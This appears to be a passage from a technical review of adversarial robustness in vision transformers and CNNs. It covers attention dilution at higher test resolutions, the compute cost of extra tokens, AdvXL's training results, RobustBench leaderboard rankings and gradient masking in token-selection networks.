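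Transformers have a further problem, because the softmax divides a fixed total of attention among more tokens. Suppose that one token receives half of the class token's attention at 224 pixels and the other 196 entries share the rest equally. At 288 pixels there are 324 others, and if all the scores stay the same, the token's share falls to 38%. Bruce (2026), in *Spread Too Thin*, measured this dilution in normally trained transformers, and proposes multiplying every attention score by

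λ = ln N′ / ln N′_train

where N′ counts all the tokens, including the class token. At 288 pixels λ is 1.09, which restores the share in this example to one half.

Dilution is not always harmful. Bruce notes that if every token were copied the same number of times, each region of the image would keep its total share of the attention. The large losses also occur at sizes far beyond those Singh and colleagues tested. DeiT-S's accuracy falls from 79.9% at 224 pixels to 41.2% at 896, where it has sixteen times as many patches. At that token count, rescaling raised accuracy in all eleven classifiers Bruce tested on resized photographs, but the median recovery was only about a third of the loss. Interpolated position vectors can't be the only problem, since three of the eleven encode positions by rotation instead and also gained from rescaling.

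These tests measure only clean accuracy. Rescaling could help a robust ViT-S at 288 or 384 pixels, but it also magnifies any change an attacker makes to the attention scores. Running AutoAttack on the rescaled network would test this without any training.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Four tests on an existing robust network, such as ViT-S with a ConvStem, could separate most of the effects. Bruce compares enlarged crops with resized originals for a similar purpose. Tests of attacks also have to vary the point at which the attacker acts.

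| Test | Steps | Tokens | Relative object width | Extra detail | Values attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Resize to 256, crop to 224, attack | 196 | 1.00 | No | 150,528 |
| Enlarge, then attack | Resize to 256, crop to 224, enlarge to 288, attack | 324 | 1.29 | No | 248,832 |
| Attack, then enlarge | Resize to 256, crop to 224, attack, enlarge to 288 | 324 | 1.29 | No | 150,528 |
| Full resolution | Resize to 329, crop to 288, attack | 324 | 1.29 | Yes | 248,832 |

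The full-resolution test differs from "enlarge, then attack" only in image detail, so it should give higher robust accuracy if detail matters and the same accuracy if it doesn't. The difference between "enlarge, then attack" and "attack, then enlarge" measures what the attacker gains from the extra values. Comparing "attack, then enlarge" with the baseline measures the combined effect of larger objects and more tokens on the network, since the attacker's input is the same in both. Each attack should run until more steps stop lowering accuracy, because a fixed number of steps may search a larger image less thoroughly and make the network look more robust than it is.

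In these tests, object size and token count still increase together. Resizing to 329 pixels and cropping to 224 would enlarge the objects and keep 196 tokens, but the crop would show 68% of the photograph's width instead of 87.5%. The comparison would have to use photographs whose main object fits inside the smaller crop.

Testing whether the mismatch is the cause requires new adversarial training at 224 pixels. If the training regions cover 54% to 100% of the photograph instead of 8% to 100%, the average size ratio becomes 1. Robust accuracy should then peak near 224 pixels if the mismatch is the cause, and the peak should stay near 256 or 288 if it is not. The narrower range also weakens the augmentation and may lower accuracy at every size, so the location of the peak matters more than its height.

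### ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels

A much larger apparent gain appears in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, which introduced AdvXL. Wang, Li and colleagues list one robust ConvNeXt-L with a ConvStem at two test sizes. They credit the network to Singh and colleagues, whose own paper covers models only up to ConvNeXt-B.

| Test size | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 77.0 | 57.7 | 47.0 | 22.2 |
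| 320 | 78.2 | 59.4 | 56.2 | 33.8 |

The ℓ∞ gain of 1.7 points is in line with the other networks, although ConvNeXt-B gained only 0.5 points at 320 pixels. The gains of 9.2 points under ℓ2 and 11.6 under ℓ1 are out of line with them. Wang and colleagues give the same radii for all their rows, 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1, and mention no rescaling for the larger image. If they kept the radii fixed, the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks could change each input value less on average at 320 pixels.

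| Norm | Radius in the paper | Radius at 320 px with the same budget per value as at 224 | Radius at 224 px with the same budget per value as the paper's radius at 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 2 | 2.86 | 1.40 |
| ℓ1 | 75 | 153 | 37 |

The weaker attack could explain the entire ℓ2 gain. At 224 pixels, accuracy falls from 77.0% without an attack to 47.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 2. A straight line between these points gives 56.0% at a radius of 1.40, almost exactly the 56.2% measured at 320 pixels.

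The same estimate for ℓ1 gives 50%, well above the measured 33.8%. Halving the budget per value apparently does not halve the strength of an ℓ1 attack, perhaps because the attacker can still change 75 values across their full range by concentrating on a few pixels. Some of the ℓ1 gain could therefore be real, but we cannot tell how much because the budget is weaker.

Singh and colleagues scaled the ℓ2 radius with image size and found only marginal gains on 1,000 images, although the networks with a ConvStem kept nearly the same ℓ2 accuracy even at much higher resolutions. A real ℓ2 gain of nine points for ConvNeXt-L is therefore unlikely. Singh and colleagues did not report a test with a rescaled ℓ1 radius.

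Even the ℓ∞ gain is large enough to change rankings. In the table from Wang and colleagues, another research group's ConvNeXt-L scores 58.5%, which places it above this network at 224 pixels and below it at 320. A fair comparison would let both networks use their best test size. (Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their own largest networks at 336 pixels, so those scores do not measure a test-time change.)

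As of late 2026, no later study seems to have varied the test resolution of robust transformers systematically. Comparisons between separately trained networks don't isolate the effect of test resolution and can show the opposite trend. *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) attached CLIP image encoders for 224-pixel and 336-pixel inputs to the same language model. Under PGD at 4/255, accuracy on questions about images fell from 73.9% to 53.8% with the smaller input and from 70.0% to 28.6% with the larger. The encoders had no adversarial training, and each had its own weights, so the larger drop does not contradict the gains reported by Singh and colleagues.

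## What extra tokens cost, and training with fewer of them

Halving the patch side of a ViT-B quadruples its token count and multiplies its computation by about 4.5. Adversarial training multiplies the computation again because it runs the network several times on every image. In AdvXL, a large-scale project, Wang and colleagues showed that using a quarter of the tokens for most of this training lowers robust accuracy by two percentage points. In the same experiments, more training data raised robust accuracy far more than extra tokens did, although nobody has tested extra tokens at the largest scale.

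### The cost of one forward pass

The cost of running a vision transformer depends on its width D, its number of layers and its number of tokens N, which here includes the class token. If one multiplication plus one addition counts as a single operation, each layer needs

- 3ND² operations to compute a query, a key and a value vector for every token;
- N²D to score every pair of tokens;
- N²D to add up the value vectors with the resulting weights;
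- ND² to pass these sums through one more matrix;
- 8ND² for the small two-layer network, whose middle layer is 4D wide.

The total per layer is

12ND² + 2N²D

ViT-B has 12 layers and a width of 768, which gives the following costs per image.

| Image side | Patch side | N | Operations, billions | Relative cost | Share from the N² term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 16 | 50 | 4.29 | 0.25 | 1% |
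| 224 | 16 | 197 | 17.45 | 1.00 | 4% |
| 256 | 16 | 257 | 23.05 | 1.32 | 5% |
| 288 | 16 | 325 | 29.55 | 1.69 | 7% |
| 336 | 16 | 442 | 41.14 | 2.36 | 9% |
| 224 | 8 | 785 | 78.03 | 4.47 | 15% |

The patch embedding adds 0.12 billion operations at 224 pixels, for a total of 17.56 billion. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) lists 17.57 billion for DeiT-B, which has the same dimensions.

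At these sizes, compute grows only slightly faster than the token count. The N² term is N/(6D) times as large as the other term, so in ViT-B the two are equal only at 4,608 tokens. With single-pixel patches, which give 50,176 image tokens, the N² term would account for 92% of the compute. Memory can become a problem sooner, since a simple implementation stores an attention weight for every pair of tokens, and shrinking patches from 16 pixels to 8 gives 16 times as many pairs.

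Other changes that raise robust accuracy add much less compute than halving the patch side. The ConvStem that Singh and colleagues recommend adds 2% to the compute of ViT-B. Testing that network at 256 pixels instead of 224 raised robust accuracy by 1.1 points, with 32% more compute per prediction and no extra compute in training.

### Training and attacking

Ordinary training runs the network forwards and backwards once per image. Adversarial training with K-step PGD does this K times to find the perturbation and once more to update the weights, so it takes about K + 1 times as much compute. With three steps, training ViT-B/8 adversarially takes about 18 times as much compute per image as training ViT-B/16 on clean images.

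The factor K + 1 is a slight overestimate. A backward pass in ordinary training computes gradients for both the activations and the weights, and each set takes about as much compute as a forward pass. The attack needs no weight gradients, so a careful implementation can do a PGD step with the compute of two forward passes instead of three. Adversarial training with three PGD steps then takes three times as much compute as ordinary training, instead of four. Under either estimate, the multiplier is the same for every patch size, so adversarial training raises the absolute compute that extra tokens require but leaves their relative compute unchanged.

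The compute needed for evaluation grows by the same ratio, and it is already large. On an image that withstands every attack, the first two parts of AutoAttack take 1,000 gradient steps, and Square Attack can add 5,000 forward passes. Even without FAB, that comes to about 7,000 forward passes, or 122 trillion operations for ViT-B/16 and 546 trillion for ViT-B/8. A more robust network also takes longer to evaluate, because more images withstand the early attacks and must go through the later ones. A 4.5-fold increase in compute would hardly deter an attacker who wants to fool the network on a single image.

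### Pre-training on small images

AdvXL saves computation by splitting adversarial training into two stages. In the default version, a ViT-B/16 first trains on ImageNet for 200 epochs (256 million samples) at 112 pixels, with a one-step attack. It then trains much more briefly at 224 pixels, with a three-step attack.

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of reducing the token count in the first stage: shrinking the image, removing random patches, and keeping only one large block of neighbouring patches. They then fine-tuned all the networks in the same way on full images. The last column of the table is an estimate from the compute formula and assumes that the full-size baseline also went through both stages.

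| Input in pre-training | Image tokens | Clean | PGD-20 | Stated compute | Compute with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels, all patches | 196 | 75.5 | 54.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 160 pixels | 100 | 74.7 | 53.9 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 112 pixels | 49 | 73.0 | 52.5 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 96 pixels | 36 | 70.0 | 49.9 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 224 pixels, one block of half the patches | 98 | 72.3 | 52.0 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
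| 224 pixels, random half of the patches | 98 | 72.0 | 51.9 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 224 pixels, one block of a quarter | 49 | 70.6 | 49.3 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 224 pixels, random quarter | 49 | 67.3 | 46.5 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Shrinking the image to 160 pixels halves the token count and lowers robust accuracy by only 0.6 points. The loss grows faster at smaller sizes, reaching 2.0 points at 112 pixels and 4.6 at 96.

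The three rows with 49 tokens make a well-controlled comparison, because token count, patch size and input dimension are all equal during pre-training. Each patch holds 768 values, and the attacker can usefully change 37,632 values in each case, since changes to removed patches have no effect. Robust accuracy still ranges from 46.5% to 52.5%, depending on what the tokens contain. Shrinking the image keeps the whole scene at lower detail, which evidently prepares the network better than showing it a quarter of the scene at full detail.

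The stated compute covers only pre-training. The formula puts the cost of a 160-pixel, 112-pixel or 96-pixel image at 0.50, 0.25 and 0.18 times the cost of a 224-pixel image, exactly the ratios in the table, which leaves no room for a fine-tuning stage that costs the same in every run. With fine-tuning on 38.4 million images, the number given for the project's standard runs, the 112-pixel recipe needs 42% of the baseline's compute. That is a saving of 58%, not 75%. (The description of this particular comparison gives 20 epochs of fine-tuning, or about 26 million images, which would make the saving 63%.)

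Wang and colleagues put the compute for fine-tuning at about 60% of that for pre-training, but the formula gives 81% for 20 epochs and 122% for 38.4 million images. Each fine-tuning image takes about eight times as much compute as a pre-training image because it has four times as many tokens and needs four passes instead of two.

### What fine-tuning adds

Without fine-tuning, the network pre-trained at 112 pixels has a robust accuracy of 39.3% under PGD-20. Fine-tuning raises this by 13.2 points, to 52.5%, and raises clean accuracy by 4.5 points. The network pre-trained at 160 pixels gains 10.7 points of robust accuracy from fine-tuning, but only 0.3 points of clean accuracy.

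Image size and attack strength change together in this stage, so the gain does not directly measure the value of extra tokens. Another AdvXL comparison roughly separates the two effects. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 112-pixel network on full-size images with the same one-step attack as in pre-training, it reached 50.6%, so 11.3 of the 13.2 points did not require a stronger attack. Using two steps raised the score to 52.3%, and three to 52.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.0%.

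Extra training time does not seem to explain the 11.3-point gain either, because using the same compute for longer pre-training gave much worse results. Most of the gain therefore seems to depend on training with full-size images. Some of it may still come from correcting a mismatch between training and testing. If Wang and colleagues tested the untuned network at 224 pixels, the test images contained objects twice as large as those in its training images and produced four times as many tokens.

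Pre-training did not need strong attacks. The final robust accuracy was 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% with one, two and three attack steps, although three steps take twice as much pre-training compute as one. The compute saved by using fewer steps could instead be used to process more tokens. By the formula, a 160-pixel image with a one-step attack takes almost the same compute as a 112-pixel image with a three-step attack, and the 160-pixel network's robust accuracy was 1.4 points higher.

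### Larger networks and more data

Wang and colleagues next increased the network size, the variety of the data and the number of training images. Besides standard ImageNet (ImageNet-1K), they used ImageNet-21K (about 13 million images in 19,000 classes) and two collections of captioned web images, LAION-400M and DataComp-1B. The web images have no class labels, so the network learned to match each image to its caption, as encoded by a frozen CLIP-type text encoder. All runs ended with the same fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K at 224 pixels.

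| Network | Pre-training data | Images seen | Image tokens in pre-training | Compute, 10¹⁹ operations | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 49 | 0.5 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 196 | 1.2 (estimate) | 75.5 | 54.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 49 | 1.7 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 64 | 5.7 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
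| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 49 | 1.7 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 49 | 3.4 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 36 | 8.1 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 49 | 8.8 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 36 | 38.6 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

These compute totals include fine-tuning. For the first row, the formula gives 0.22 for pre-training and 0.27 for fine-tuning, which together round to the stated 0.5. The totals count only forward passes and omit backward passes, so the actual arithmetic is roughly three times as large, but the ratios between rows are still informative.

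On ImageNet-1K, extra tokens are at least as good a use of compute as a larger network. Giving ViT-B/16 four times the tokens in pre-training raises robust accuracy from 52.5% to 54.5%. Keeping the small images and switching to ViT-L/16 raises it to 54.7%, but takes about 50% more compute than ViT-B/16 with extra tokens and gives slightly lower clean accuracy. The 0.2-point difference in robust accuracy is about one standard error, even for a test on all 50,000 validation images.

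ViT-H/14 beats ViT-L/16 by only another 0.2 points, at more than three times the compute. Its first training stage also used a two-step attack instead of a one-step attack, so more parameters, smaller patches and a stronger attack together produced almost no gain, though each might have helped. ImageNet-1K seems too small for a network of this size.

Pre-training on the more varied ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet-1K, with the same number of images seen and no more compute, raised ViT-L/16 from 54.7% to 56.1%. Increasing the number of images seen about threefold raised it to 58.3%. On ImageNet-21K, ViT-H/14 led ViT-L/16 by 2.2 points, even though it now had fewer tokens per image in pre-training (36 versus 49).

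ViT-H/14 scored 54.9% with ImageNet-1K pre-training and 68.2% with DataComp-1B, even though the pre-training images shrank from 112 to 84 pixels. The training schedule changed along with the data, so the 13.3-point gain cannot be divided between them, but extra tokens cannot be the cause because the smaller images produced fewer tokens. More tokens might have raised the score further, but Wang and colleagues do not report a DataComp-1B run with 112-pixel images, which by the formula would have needed about 70% more total compute.

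The small-image recipe also favours plain transformers over networks that merge their tokens. A Swin transformer halves its grid several times, so a 112-pixel image ends as a 3 by 3 grid, smaller than the model's 7 by 7 attention window. Wang and colleagues could not train Swin effectively without changing its design, but ConvNeXt did work. On ImageNet-1K, ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B/16 by 54.2% to 52.5%, but with LAION-400M, ViT-L/16 beat ConvNeXt-L by 62.2% to 58.5%.

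### The 336-pixel stage

The two strongest AdvXL networks went through a third training stage of five ImageNet epochs (6.4 million images) at 336 pixels. With 14-pixel patches, this resolution raises the number of image tokens from 256 to 576 and the compute for a forward pass through ViT-H/14 by a factor of 2.3. Because the stage is so short, it added only about 1.0 to the 38.6 in the table above.

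After this stage, ViT-H/14 scored 69.8% under AutoAttack. ViT-g/14, which has about a billion parameters, scored 71.0%, 11.4 points above the best earlier network in the comparison. Wang and colleagues have released the weights of both.

The effect of the extra resolution cannot be isolated, because the third stage combined five more epochs of adversarial training with a larger test image, and no control run continued at 224 pixels. The stage as a whole probably helped. ViT-H/14 scored 68.2% under PGD-20 before it and 69.8% afterwards under AutoAttack, which is usually the stronger attack, though the two scores may come from different sets of images. For ViT-g/14, the paper gives no score from before the stage. A suitable control would use the same compute for about twelve more epochs at 224 pixels, then run AutoAttack on both the control and the higher-resolution network at both image sizes.

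ViT-g/14 also scored 70.4% under ℓ2 attacks and 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks. These attacks were weaker per input value than at 224 pixels, because the radii stayed at 2 and 75 instead of rising to 3 and about 169 to match the larger input. The stated leads of 14.2 and 12.9 points are over a ConvNeXt-L tested at 320 pixels, which had nearly the same advantage, so these comparisons are fairer than comparisons with the 224-pixel networks.

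Wang and colleagues estimate that training on all 5.12 billion images at full resolution with strong attacks would have taken about 20 times as much compute. The formula reproduces this figure for ViT-g/14 if "full resolution" means 336 pixels and the attack has three steps. At 224 pixels the factor would be about 9.

### The most robust networks as of 2026

The public ImageNet leaderboard has changed little since AdvXL. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined all 30 robust ImageNet networks on RobustBench and found that the newest entry on the whole site dated from 2024. A copy of the leaderboard at Ecosyste.ms ranks the networks by their lowest robust accuracy under any known attack. The table shows a selection.

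| Rank | Network | First patches or grid spacing, pixels | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L with MIMIR, a masked-image pre-training method | 4 | 78.6 | 59.7 |
| 2 | Swin-L | 4 | 78.9 | 59.6 |
| 3 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 4 | 78.8 | 58.9 |
| 5 | ConvNeXt-L | 4 | 78.0 | 58.5 |
| 12 | ViT-B + ConvStem | 16 | 76.3 | 54.7 |
| 19 | XCiT-L12 | 16 | 73.8 | 47.6 |

The first eleven networks all start from a grid with a spacing of 4 pixels and merge positions later. This is weak evidence for small patches, because most of these networks are also larger than the best vision transformer on the list, a ViT-B. Compared with networks of its own size, ViT-B with a ConvStem is 1.5 points behind Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem, but these differ from it in much more than grid spacing.

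AdvXL does not appear in this copy, although its 71.0% is more than 11 points above first place. The difference in training data is a likely reason for the gap, since Bunzel notes that 29 of the 30 listed networks used no additional data. AdvXL's 14-pixel patches are coarser than the first grid of any of the top eleven networks, so high robust accuracy evidently does not require a fine grid.

The choice of attack changes which model ranks first. Bunzel puts MeanSparse first, with 62.12% under AutoAttack, but its best-known accuracy on the leaderboard is 58.92%. MeanSparse takes an already robust network and adds an operator that suppresses small deviations of the features from their mean. RobustBench notes that a CIFAR-10 version fell from 75.28% to 73.10% under an attack that replaces the operator's gradient with an approximation, and a similar attack probably explains the ImageNet drop.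 The ImageNet version appears to build on the plain Swin-L, which scores 59.56%, so the operator seems to give no benefit against attacks adapted to it.

The choice of test images also affects the score. Reznik and colleagues list 62.3% for the plain Swin-L on their 1,000 images, almost three points above its leaderboard score. All four networks in their study trained on 224-pixel images, which is still the usual size.

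Robust versions of CLIP, which classify images by comparing them with text, often use larger patches. *LORE* (2025) and *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), two methods for adversarially fine-tuning a CLIP image encoder, both report their main results for ViT-B/32, which cuts CLIP's usual 224-pixel input into 49 patches. A ViT-B/32 takes a quarter as much compute to run as a ViT-B/16. The 2026 paper cites consistency with earlier work as its reason for using ViT-B/32, and also notes that fine-tuning all of an image encoder's parameters takes a lot of compute. Its standard attack radius is 1/255, so its scores are not comparable with those on the ImageNet leaderboard.

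Other groups have used 14-pixel patches. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) extends FARE, an established fine-tuning method for CLIP image encoders, from ViT-L/14 to ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, and tests the models at 2/255 with the first two attacks of AutoAttack. ViT-g/14 did worse on ImageNet, perhaps because it was trained with a smaller batch size. All three models use the same patch size, so the comparison cannot show its effect.

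The AdvXL networks also serve as image encoders for language models. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) and *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) connect several robust classifiers to CLIP by training a single linear map between their feature spaces. Under attack, the two AdvXL encoders classified images from unfamiliar datasets better than a ViT-B/16, a ConvNeXt-L and two ResNet-type networks adversarially trained on ImageNet alone. Both papers attribute this to the scale of the training data and the use of CLIP's text encoder. The AdvXL encoders also have smaller patches than the ViT-B/16 and finished training at a higher resolution, but they are so much larger that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either difference.

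*Double Visual Defense* (2025) provides more evidence that training data matter. It compares ΔCLIP, which was adversarially pre-trained on varied data, with CLIP models that were adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet after pre-training. On Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of car models, ΔCLIP's robust accuracy was almost seven times that of FARE, one of the fine-tuned models. The paper attributes the fine-tuned models' weakness to overfitting on ImageNet.

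### Letting the network choose its tokens

A network can select which tokens to process instead of using fewer tokens for every image. Akkaya and colleagues modified DeiT to do this, inspired by the way human eyes fix on parts of a scene. Small convolutions first give each token information about its surroundings at three scales. In every layer, a linear function of each token then determines whether that token is selected. Selected tokens go through attention and the two-layer network, while the others skip the layer unchanged and remain available to the next one. A penalty during training keeps the share of selected tokens near a chosen budget.

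On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the small version with a budget of 50% selected 56% of the tokens on average. It needed 3.01 billion operations per image, 35% fewer than DeiT-S, and its clean accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 80.9% for DeiT-S. These savings apply only to inference. The number of selected tokens varies between images in a batch, so during training the network processes all the tokens and masks out the unselected ones. The method would therefore not reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. Akkaya and colleagues also caution that fewer operations may not make predictions faster, because rearranging the tokens takes time.

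Akkaya and colleagues report that average accuracy under attack rose from 26.3% for DeiT-S to 33.3%, without adversarial training. That average includes images with random noise. Over the twelve attacks alone, it rose from 22.3% to 29.7%. Most of those attacks were weak, with ten steps or fewer. The researchers ran two of the four AutoAttack components, but for 10 steps instead of the usual 100, and did not run Square Attack. The table gives accuracy under four of the attacks, all at a radius of 8/255.

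| Attack | DeiT-S | Budget 100% | Budget 50% | Budget 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step from a random start | 21.9 | 34.7 | 24.9 | 32.0 |
| Ten plain steps | 6.5 | 11.8 | 17.9 | 41.5 |
| Ten steps of AutoAttack's version of PGD | 8.9 | 7.1 | 15.2 | 46.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 0.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 16.6 |

At a budget of 20%, a single step does more damage than ten plain steps or ten steps of AutoAttack's PGD. More steps should make an attack stronger, so this is a typical sign of gradient masking. A likely cause is the yes-or-no decision to select each token. A small change to a token usually doesn't change that decision, so the gradient doesn't show how the perturbation could alter the selection. Akkaya and colleagues computed their attacks through this hard decision rather than the smooth approximation they used in training.

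The momentum attack, the most damaging in the table, reduces the 50% network to 3.1% accuracy on its own, compared with 2.5% for the version that processes every token. Skipping half the tokens therefore makes almost no difference under this attack. The 20% network keeps 16.6% accuracy, but given its other scores, it is the network that most needs testing with a better attack.

A stronger test would pass gradients through the smooth approximation, run for at least 100 steps and add Square Attack. It would also have to include an adversarially trained version, which might learn to select tokens that are hard to disturb, or whose token selection might give the attacker a new target.
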